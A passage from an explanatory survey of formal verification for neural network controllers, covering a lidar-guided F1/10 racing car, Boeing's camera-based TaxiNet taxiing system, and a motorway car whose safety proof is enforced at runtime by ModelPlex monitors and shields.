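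Verisig, the tool that Ivanov's group used, avoids much of this by computing with Taylor models. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its worst-case error. The polynomial expresses each quantity in terms of the starting position y₀, so the offset after one step is y₀ − 0.5y₀ = 0.5y₀, which is exact.

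A real network isn't a polynomial, though. Suppose the approximation adds an error of up to 0.2 centimetres at each step. When we add two Taylor models, the polynomials can cancel but the error intervals simply add up. The error e after k steps therefore follows

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ + 0.5eₖ + 0.2

It is 0.2 centimetres after one step, 0.5 after two, and 51.5 after twelve. The proof now fails at the twelfth step instead of the fourth, still far short of 70.

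One remedy is to absorb the error interval into the polynomial from time to time, so that later steps can cancel it as well. Le and colleagues use a version of this called shrink wrapping. Another remedy is to divide the starting positions into narrower subsets, over which a polynomial fits the network more closely. Ivanov's group began with 40 subsets, each half a centimetre wide. If that failed, they tried 100 subsets and then 200.

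### Which wall does the ray hit?

The scanner adds difficulties of its own. If the car is d metres from a wall and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the shortest line to it, the ray travels

d / cos φ

For a car in the middle of the hallway, d is 0.75 metres. If the car turns by one degree, the reading of a ray that points straight at the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre. The reading of a ray at 80 degrees, almost parallel to the wall, changes from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. An uncertainty of one degree in the heading can therefore become an uncertainty of almost half a metre in one of the network's inputs.

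Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and each wall has its own formula, so the analysis has to split and follow a separate path for each. If a tool treats each ray separately, every uncertain ray can double the number of paths, and more splits can follow at later steps. A full scan has a ray every quarter of a degree, so if the heading is uncertain by one degree, about four rays are uncertain at every corner in view. With 21 rays spread over the same arc, usually at most one is.

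### Twenty-one rays out of 1,081

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks, each with two hidden layers. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3, which is designed to make training more stable. Twelve of the networks took 21 laser rays as input, and the other four took 41 or 61.

| Rays | Neurons per layer | Result | Average time per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 4,126 to 8,641 seconds |
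| 21 | 128 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 13,573 to 22,994 seconds |
| 41 | 64 | 98 of 100 subsets finished | 11,915 seconds |
| 41 | 128 | Not finished | – |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | Not finished | – |

For one of the larger networks, checking all 100 subsets took 19 days of processor time and covered seven seconds of driving. The subsets don't depend on one another, so a machine with 80 processor cores can check many at once and shorten the wait. But only the car's starting sideways position varied. If the researchers had also divided a range of starting headings into 40 parts, they would have had 40 times as many subsets.

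The neural network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the computing time. Most of the rest went to calculating the car's motion and the geometry of the rays, so the faster network verifiers described in the aircraft case would not have saved much time.

A car may not need all 1,081 rays. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a racing controller that uses 170. More than 300 brought no improvement, and 20 were too few, although earlier controllers had worked with 20 in a simpler simulator. Even with few rays, the network can be too large to verify. The small robot in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) avoids obstacles with only 13 rays, but its network has 1.01 million parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network Ivanov's group verified.

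### Back in the real hallway

The researchers then put all twelve 21-ray networks on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each network drove ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway as it was. These are the numbers of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall:

| Training | Neurons per layer | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
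|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG | 128 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 | 64 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All | | 109 of 120 (91%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

The crashes came from faulty scanner readings. When a laser ray hits a shiny surface, it can bounce away and never return, so the scanner reports open space, as it would for a gap in the wall. The model did not include these faults, but it was otherwise fairly accurate, with more than 90% of the unreflected rays within 5 centimetres of the predicted distance. Covering the shiny surfaces removed most of the faults, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to those that were left.

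The 91% may slightly overstate how well the proofs held in practice, because the researchers counted a run as safe if the car didn't touch a wall. A car that passed 10 centimetres from the wall would have counted as safe even though it violated the property they had verified.

The verified networks also performed about as well as the unverified ones. With the surfaces covered, the ten verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one unverified network completed eight. Ivanov and colleagues point out that networks that were hard to verify were sensitive to small changes in their inputs and behaved unsafely in the real world. Their figures support this overall, but the training algorithm could entirely explain the pattern, because all six TD3 networks were easy to verify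 and crashed less than the DDPG networks. Among the DDPG networks, the easiest to verify was safe in only two of its ten runs in the unmodified hallway.

The researchers could reproduce the crashes in simulation once they knew what to look for. They removed five random rays around the corner and tested four of the networks again. The networks were now safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the real hallway. However, the researchers couldn't train a network that coped with the faults.

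### Putting the faults into the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, trained a network on the recordings from the 2020 runs to predict which rays fail at which positions. This avoided verifying the car against every combination of missing rays. If any five of 21 rays can fail, there are 20,349 combinations at every step, and most would never occur in a real hallway. The researchers trained a second network to clean up the faulty scans before they reached the controller, and then verified the whole system for one right turn.

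The proof succeeded, but it required 8,236 subsets, which took almost three hours each on average. Run one after another, they would have taken 2.8 years. Proving a similar property for the same controller with a fault-free scanner had required 40 subsets and less than four days. The increase arose partly because the analysis often couldn't determine whether the fault model would remove a particular ray, so it had to follow both possibilities.

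The learned fault model also made the simulation somewhat too easy. One controller that had crashed in all ten real runs got through 29% of the simulated ones. Waite and colleagues had only 115 recorded drives, so they trained on all of them, which left none for testing. They didn't try the verified system on the physical car.

### Benchmarks without a scanner

Ivanov proposed the F1/10 car as a benchmark for ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. In *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, an organiser posting as ttj suggested leaving it out that year because probably no tool except Verisig could analyse it. The competition still had no lidar benchmark in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks for neural network controllers, none with more than about 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs. The tools solved almost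 exactly the same cases as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), though one tool became several times faster on some of them.

Growing errors remain a problem on these smaller systems. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds at 50 commands a second, or 500 rounds. Only the tool CORA produced a proof, and it had to shrink each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving about a fortieth of the original set of starting states. No tool has fully solved a spacecraft docking problem, although simulated runs look safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the problem's unusually complicated safety rule.

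More encouragingly, changing how a controller is trained can make it much faster to verify. Two controllers steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The benchmarks also show that a small modelling choice can change the result. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming the controller updates its command 20 times a second. A fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation. All four results can be correct, but an engineer would need to know which assumption fits the hardware.

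### Counting mistakes instead of bounding them

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) returned to a simulated F1/10 car with 21 rays. They represented the car's position on a coarse grid and measured how often the network misjudged it in each situation, without analysing the inside of the network. From these rates, they calculated the probability that the car would collide or fail to finish a track segment in time.

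They analysed a straight, a left turn and a right turn separately, which took about six minutes in total, and could then combine the results for any track almost at once. From a good starting position, the worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. The guarantee is much weaker if nobody knows the order of the segments in advance. For any sequence of k segments made up of right turns and straights, the bound on the probability of an error is 1 − 0.87ᵏ, or 43% for four segments.

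Watson and colleagues warn against taking these percentages literally, because the grid is so coarse. The error rates also come from simulated scans, so they don't account for shiny walls.

Other researchers have tried to keep the full reachability calculation for even larger inputs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, analysed simulated controllers that read camera images of 96 by 96 pixels, with a trained network standing in for the camera. For a pole on a cart, they reduced the share of starting states without a verdict from 21.9% to 8.2% by splitting the states in the direction that most affected the controller's actions. (The next case deals with cameras.)

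### Measuring the reality gap

A proof could account for the difference between model and robot if that difference had a known bound. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate such a bound from data for each state and command, and design a controller that tolerates any error within it. They tested this on a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. So far the bound covers the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but not the gap between the simulator and the physical robot.

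This approach suits small, regular errors better than missing laser rays. If a wall is 0.8 metres away and the ray vanishes, the scanner reports 5 metres, an error of 4.2 metres. A controller that had to tolerate errors of that size on every ray would have almost no useful information for steering. Detecting the faults while the car drives would help more. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses one of the F1/10 controllers to test runtime monitors with three or five rays missing.

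*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into sensing errors, computing delays, and physical differences such as tyre grip. It recommends checking whether the controller that ranks first in simulation also ranks first on the track. Delays alone could use up much of the F1/10 car's safety margin. At 2.4 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay between scan and steering lets the car travel 12 centimetres towards a wall that it must stay 30 centimetres away from, and the equations behind the proofs do not include this delay.

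## An aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera

The proofs about the racing car used a formula for the distance each laser ray should measure, but no such formula exists for a camera image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line. Boeing supplied two safety rules. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a sharper angle.

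### No formula for a picture

A specification for TaxiNet might require that if an image shows the aircraft one metre left of the centreline, the network's estimate must be close to one metre left. But the computer receives the image as an array of 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours), and nobody can write a formula that picks out the arrays showing an aircraft one metre left of the line. The same position produces different arrays depending on the sun, the rain, the skid marks, and whether the camera sees a painted dash or the gap between two dashes. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, "the intruder is straight ahead" could be written as a range of angles.

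Checking every possible image is infeasible, even when the images are tiny. Some researchers use a smaller network for the same task, with grey images of 8 × 16 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would still give 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and almost none would look like a taxiway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established way to mathematically describe the images a system might encounter in the real world.

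Many verification studies therefore prove robustness to small pixel changes, which does have a formula. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, write it like this, for every image x:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

Here x₀ is a known image, N is the network, and ‖ ‖ means the largest difference in any single number. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no estimate changes by more than δ.

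The formula doesn't require the estimates to be right. A network that output "on the centreline, pointing straight ahead" for every image would satisfy it, but the aircraft would never correct its course. The property also covers only small changes to images already collected, and a shadow across the tarmac can change many pixels by far more than ε.

Even this weaker property can be hard to prove. Bukhari and colleagues trained a network on 385 images to guide a toy car along a Lego road. When they allowed each normalised pixel value to change by 0.001, their tool could prove only that the network would place the middle of the road between columns 9 and 107 of a 112-pixel-wide image. That range is too wide to be useful for steering, though much of it may come from the tool's over-approximation.

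### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce the images instead of specifying them. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two "latent" numbers that stand for everything else that can vary, such as which part of a dash is in view. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.)

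If we connect the generator's output to the steering network's input, we get one combined network with four inputs. The pixels become internal values that nobody has to specify, and ordinary verification tools can analyze the combined network.

The test case was a simulated Cessna with a camera on its right wing, taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. The team trained the generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of that runway, all from a flight simulator and reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The steering angle φ, in degrees, depends on the network's estimates of the position p and the heading θ:

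φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 5 metres off centre but pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed the range of steering angles that any image from the generator could cause. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

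The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position with a reasonably small heading error. It is inconclusive only when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold for images that the generator can produce, so the weakest premise is that those images include what the camera will see. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. Most distances were small, but the generator had learned from those same training images. It also produced odd-looking images at the extremes of its two latent numbers, so the team narrowed the range of each from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This barely changed the measured distances,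 but it removed 36% of the combinations of latent numbers from the proof.

The proof also doesn't cover small pixel disturbances, because the generator doesn't add them to its images. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work on the same taxiing task that found sequences of such disturbances that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. A controller could therefore be proved safe on the generator's images and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

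Later researchers tightened the proofs and improved the generators. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed two time steps together, so less error built up between them. Their method proved the taxiing aircraft safe at a point where the original method failed, using cells twice as wide and twice as high.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the latent numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. A proof can then cover a stated range of conditions, which is easier for an engineer to interpret than "latent values up to 0.8". The paper's smallest runway model has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen simulator images more faithfully than the original GAN, which has 2.76 million.

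Akinwande and colleagues applied their verification method to a simulated car that uses a camera to brake for an obstacle, rather than repeating the taxiing proof. They divided the car's starting states into 10,000 cells. With a GAN generating the camera images, Cai's group had left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects any of these generated images to a real camera.

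### A table of errors in place of the network

Boeing's TaxiNet has 24 layers and is much larger than the network Katz's group verified. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and sorted its answers into five bands of position and three of heading. These are the results for heading:

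| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers suspect that the network does better when the aircraft points left because of the camera's position. The network confused the two sides of the centreline in only 8 images, which nearly fits their statement that it makes no blatant errors of this kind, but it mistook a right heading for a left one in 211.

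An invented example shows how such a table leads to a probability of leaving the taxiway. Suppose the aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right. If the estimate is "left", the controller moves it one position to the right; if the estimate is "right", one position to the left; otherwise it goes straight on. These error rates are invented too:

| True position | Estimated left | Estimated centre | Estimated right |
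|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Centre | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The aircraft starts in the centre and has a 10% chance of being on one side or the other after one step. From either side, it returns to the centre 90% of the time, stays where it is 9% of the time, and leaves the taxiway 1% of the time, when the network mistakes one side for the other. Its chance of having left the taxiway after two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Repeating the calculation gives 0.2% after three steps and about 9% after 100.

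PRISM, a model checker that calculates with probabilities, did this for TaxiNet with 15 combinations of position and heading. Covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network. The published error rates imply that an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead receives the command to go straight only 61% of the time. The other 39% of the time, it turns unnecessarily and then has to correct its course.

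The error rates are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for this by computing confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they could cover only four steps within two hours.

A more serious weakness is that the model draws a new error at every step, as if consecutive images were unrelated. In the invented example, suppose a skid mark makes the network report "left" when the aircraft is in the centre, and the mark is still in view at the next step. If every such error is repeated once, the probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps rises from 0.1% to 10%.

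The same assumption, that images are independent, affects a safeguard in the study. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects an image if the activity of certain neurons resembles activity that accompanied large errors in the past. It rejected 18% of the images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%. The system stops if ten images in a row fail the check. If images are independent, the probability of that is about 1 in 30 million each time the system needs a reading, but in fog it could happen almost at once.

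### Which mistakes the aircraft can survive

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, modelled only the controller and the aircraft, leaving out the network. They allowed the estimates to be anything and worked backwards from the states that break Boeing's rules to find the estimates that lead there. Forbidding exactly those estimates gives the weakest assumption about the camera and network that keeps the modelled aircraft safe, so any camera and network that don't satisfy it can lead to a violation. In the terms used for the rover, this assumption is a contract for perception, which a program derives from what the other components need.

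In the three-position example, each "left" estimate moves the aircraft one position to the right, and each "right" estimate moves it one position to the left. If the aircraft starts at the centre, the weakest assumption that keeps it on the taxiway is that the numbers of "left" and "right" estimates never differ by more than one. Two "left" estimates in a row from the centre, for example, would take it off the taxiway.

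The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies its assumption, so they turned the assumption into a runtime monitor that stops the system before a forbidden estimate can take effect. The monitor doesn't use the aircraft's actual position. It has seven states for the coarsest model, which has three positions and three headings. With 101 positions, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

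PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either rule with the monitor in place. But the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 100% as the trip gets longer, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. In the invented example, the monitor would stop about 9% of 100-step trips, exactly those in which the aircraft would otherwise have left the taxiway.

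The monitor can work without the true position only because each command in the model moves the aircraft in exactly one way. It in effect tracks the aircraft by counting commands, and its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A gust of wind or a slipping nose wheel would make this tracking wrong. The aircraft needs a camera largely because counting commands is not reliable over a whole taxiway.

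The method also produces rules that come closer to the missing specification. One rule applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the centreline and has turned more than about 12 degrees to the right. It allows the network to give any of three of the nine possible answers, because all three make the controller steer left. Boeing has used such rules to help work out what to require of the network. Engineers can test the rules on labelled images, but a proof would still need a definition of all the images that correspond to that position and heading.

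### Bounds from trial runs

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines measured errors with a worst-case proof. It bounds the perception error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of the camera or the network.

Suppose we taxi 99 times and write down the network's largest position error on each run. We sort the 99 numbers and, for a confidence of 1 − α, take the one at place

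⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where N is the number of runs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 95% confidence this is the 95th smallest, say 1.8 metres. If the next run is as likely as any of the others to have the largest error, the second largest and so on, its largest error will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%. Reachability analysis then computes where the aircraft could go if every estimate were wrong by up to 1.8 metres in the worst possible direction.

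If the resulting sets contain no unsafe state, a new run is safe from beginning to end with a probability of at least 95%, provided its starting point and errors come from the same distribution as those of the trial runs. This probability is an average over starting points, so if 3% of runs start near the left edge, all of those could fail without contradicting the guarantee. It is also an average over possible sets of trial runs, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small.

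The method uses the largest error of each whole run, so it allows for errors that persist from one image to the next, which the error table didn't. But high confidence requires many runs, at least 99 for 99% confidence and at least 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

A single bound for the whole taxiway may be too cautious if the network makes large errors in only a few places. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, compute a bound for each, and share the permitted 5% among them. They tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill by camera and on a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both, the reachable sets were much smaller than with an earlier method that varied the bound over time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a simulated taxiing task with 15 combinations of position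 and heading, turning the network's answer into a set of combinations that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

### When the light changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed in their error-table study that the images an aircraft meets in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. Watson and colleagues, whose method the racing car case described, checked what happens if they don't. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, if it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead at least 90% of the time:

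| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

An operator who relied on the single table would overestimate the risk tenfold in good light and underestimate it by almost half in the dark. Separate tables solve this problem only for conditions that somebody thought to separate, so rain on a bright day, for example, would need its own table.

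The generator has a similar problem because it learned from only 200 metres of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. At a different airport, or on wet tarmac, the camera may capture images that the generator can't produce. The theorem would still be true of the generator, but it would no longer apply to the aircraft. If the inputs were physical quantities such as lighting, an operator could at least tell when the light was outside the verified range.

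The weakest assumption doesn't depend on images, so darkness alone can't invalidate it, though the monitor would stop the aircraft more often. A new airport could invalidate it if the taxiway is too narrow for the 8-metre limit. Ice could too, because the aircraft would no longer respond to steering as the model predicts.

A conformal bound no longer applies when new runs stop resembling the trial runs, whether because the light or weather has changed or because a new controller takes the aircraft through different positions. It is probably the easiest of these results to renew, since that takes only new measurements and another reachability calculation. But three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and 100 airports make 1,200 combinations. An operator who wanted 99% confidence in each would need 99 trial runs per combination, or 118,800 in total.

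## A motorway car whose proof is enforced while it drives

The proofs about ACAS Xu and the racing car each apply to one trained network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to prove everything again. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, avoided this for a simulated motorway car. Before the car drives, they proved that every action that meets a certain condition is safe. As it drives, a small program checks the condition before each action and makes the car brake if the proposed action fails, so the proof holds whichever network proposes the actions.

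The task came from a challenge for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. A car drives along a single straight lane and must not collide with another car ahead or behind. A neural network chooses between braking, keeping the same speed and accelerating.

### How much room the car needs

The condition is easiest to derive for a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down lorry. Suppose the car travels at speed v, its brakes can always slow it at a rate of at least b, its engine can accelerate it at a rate of at most A, and the controller picks a new action at least once every ε seconds.

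Braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres. If the car accelerates instead, it may be ε seconds before it can start to brake. In that time it covers Aε²/2 + εv metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which braking takes (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres. Adding the two distances and expanding the square gives

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The car may accelerate only if the lorry is further away than this. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds, the distance is

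900/12 + (2/6 + 1)(0.25 + 15) = 75 + 20.3 ≈ 95 metres

To keep the same speed, the car needs 90 metres, which is the result of the same formula with A set to 0. So if the lorry is 93 metres ahead, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 88 metres it must brake.

### From half a second to an unlimited drive

This check covers only the next half second, but an invariant extends it to a drive of any length. The invariant is that the lorry is always further away than the car's braking distance, v²/(2b).

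Suppose the lorry is 100 metres away and the car accelerates, which the condition allows. Half a second later, the lorry is 84.75 metres away and the car is doing 31 metres per second, with a braking distance of 80.1 metres, so the invariant still holds. The condition now forbids both accelerating and holding speed, so the car brakes and stops 4.7 metres short of the lorry. While the car brakes, its braking distance shrinks by exactly as much as its distance to the lorry, so the invariant can't fail.

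Prebet and colleagues wrote this kind of argument in differential dynamic logic, whose formulas can contain programs and equations of motion. For the lorry, with d as the distance to it, the theorem would be

d > v²/(2b) → [(choose; drive)*] d > 0

Here "choose" either brakes or picks any action that passes the check, and "drive" moves the car for up to ε seconds. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the statement after them is true however the program runs. The theorem therefore covers a trip of any length, whereas the proofs about the racing car covered seven seconds.

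In the full model, the other car moves too. It can brake or accelerate at any moment within its limits, and the worst case for a car behind it is that it brakes as hard as it can. If it is also doing 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 metres, so the car behind needs a gap of 95 − 56 = 39 metres to accelerate safely. When the other car is behind, the argument is reversed, and the safe response is to accelerate.

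Prebet and colleagues left all the limits as variables, so the theorem covers any speed limit, braking strength or reaction time. The theorem prover KeYmaera X ran their eight proofs in about three minutes. That is far less than the 19 days for one of the racing car's networks, but the motorway theorem leaves out the network and assumes that the car already has both cars' positions and speeds.

### Turning the proof into a monitor

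The controller in the theorem may choose any acceleration that passes the check, while a real controller is code or a network that outputs one particular action. A method called ModelPlex connects the two. It uses the values before and after a real controller's decision to check whether the controller in the theorem could have made the same change. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes how ModelPlex derives such checks automatically and proves each one correct.

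ModelPlex applies rules of logic until only arithmetic is left. If a⁺ is the acceleration that the network has just chosen, and the car won't come to a stop before the next decision, the check for the lorry is roughly

a⁺ ≤ −b or d > v²/(2b) + (a⁺/b + 1)(a⁺ε²/2 + εv)

An on-board computer needs only a few multiplications to evaluate this check. If the result is true, the theorem covers the car's next move, however the network computed it. ModelPlex derives the check from the verified model, so nobody has to do the translation by hand. This would prevent the kind of mistake found with the Jackal robot in the radiation store, where three versions of one guarantee didn't match.

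*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a second monitor, which checks whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes. If the car ahead slows at 9 m/s² when the model allows at most 8, this monitor reports that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. It can report this only after the excessive braking has started, which may be too late.

Some monitors also measure how close a system is to breaking a rule. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which gives a number for how far a run satisfies or violates a formula. With the lorry 100 metres away, the margin is about 5 metres for accelerating, 10 for holding speed and 25 for braking, so an engineer could program a warning well before the limit.

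### Simplex and shields

The Simplex architecture was already guarding complicated controllers with simple ones in the 1990s. In Simplex, an unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when the machine is about to leave the states from which the simple one can still keep it safe. Platzer compares ModelPlex monitors to those in Simplex, but adds that ModelPlex monitors come with a proof and check the whole model as well as the controller's decisions.

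Shields for reinforcement learning use the same division of labour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) generates a shield from a temporal logic specification and a coarse model of the surroundings, much as a synthesis program generates a controller. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation. It doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so it can protect a robot even during training, when the robot tries actions at random. In the paper's experiments, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

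Somebody still has to provide a model of which actions are unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement with a shield that needs only a range for the probability of each outcome, which a program can estimate from samples. The shield keeps the robot safe with a chosen probability even if the true probabilities are the worst in those ranges.

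### A thousand runs without a crash

Prebet and colleagues tested two shields on a network with 512 neurons. One always brakes when the network's choice is unsafe. The other takes whichever safe action the network rates highest. Each combination drove 1,000 simulated runs, all starting from states in which the car could still avoid a crash. The score is the reward used in training:

| Traffic | Network alone | Shield that always brakes | Shield that takes the best safe action |
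|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% crashed, score 17.63 | 0% crashed, score 16.72 | 0% crashed, score 17.63 |
| Car ahead makes an emergency stop | 99.6% crashed, score 5.44 | 0% crashed, score 16.47 | 0% crashed, score 16.47 |

The first row alone makes the network look safer than it is, because the simulated drivers in that test almost never braked hard. A thousand runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs end in a crash, but this estimate applies only to similar traffic.

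The same condition can also be used to check the network in advance. A tool called NCubeV searched for every situation in which a crash was still avoidable but the network would choose an unsafe action. After 3.6 hours it had found 14,917 regions of such situations. When the researchers started simulations from these regions, the car crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. These crashes did not appear in the original 1,000 runs, probably because the simulator starts from only a small part of the possible situations.

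The researchers then trained a network with just 32 neurons, in traffic where cars often braked hard. It completed 1,000 runs behind braking cars without a crash, but verification found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. These regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

### When the simulator breaks its own rules

In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which seemed to contradict the theorem. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator, which moves the cars in about ten small jumps per second instead of continuously. If a simulator moves a car at the speed it had at the start of each tenth of a second, braking from 30 metres per second at 6 m/s² takes 76.5 metres instead of 75. With a hundred jumps per second, it takes 75.15 metres. When the jumps were made smaller, crashes of this kind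 disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

The simulator also differed from the specification in other ways. By default, "brake" lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. The researchers changed this setting before training their own networks. The simulator always gave the car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

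These differences also affected the shields. The monitor for the surroundings would have reported a mismatch in most situations, switching off the shield that takes the best safe action. The researchers therefore reduced this monitor to a check that a crash was still avoidable. They also loosened its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The shields' perfect record is good experimental evidence, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee it, because the simulator breaks the theorem's assumptions.

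Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They attributed the differences between the simulator and the model to errors in the simulator because they had a written specification to compare it with. They acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong instead, and there may be no specification to check against.

### What retraining changes

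The results for the first network did not carry over to the second, so NCubeV had to analyse it from scratch. But the theorem about safe actions needed no change, because it does not depend on the network's weights. A shielded car could therefore keep learning on the road. Even if its network got much worse, the car would only brake more often and could not take an action that fails the check.

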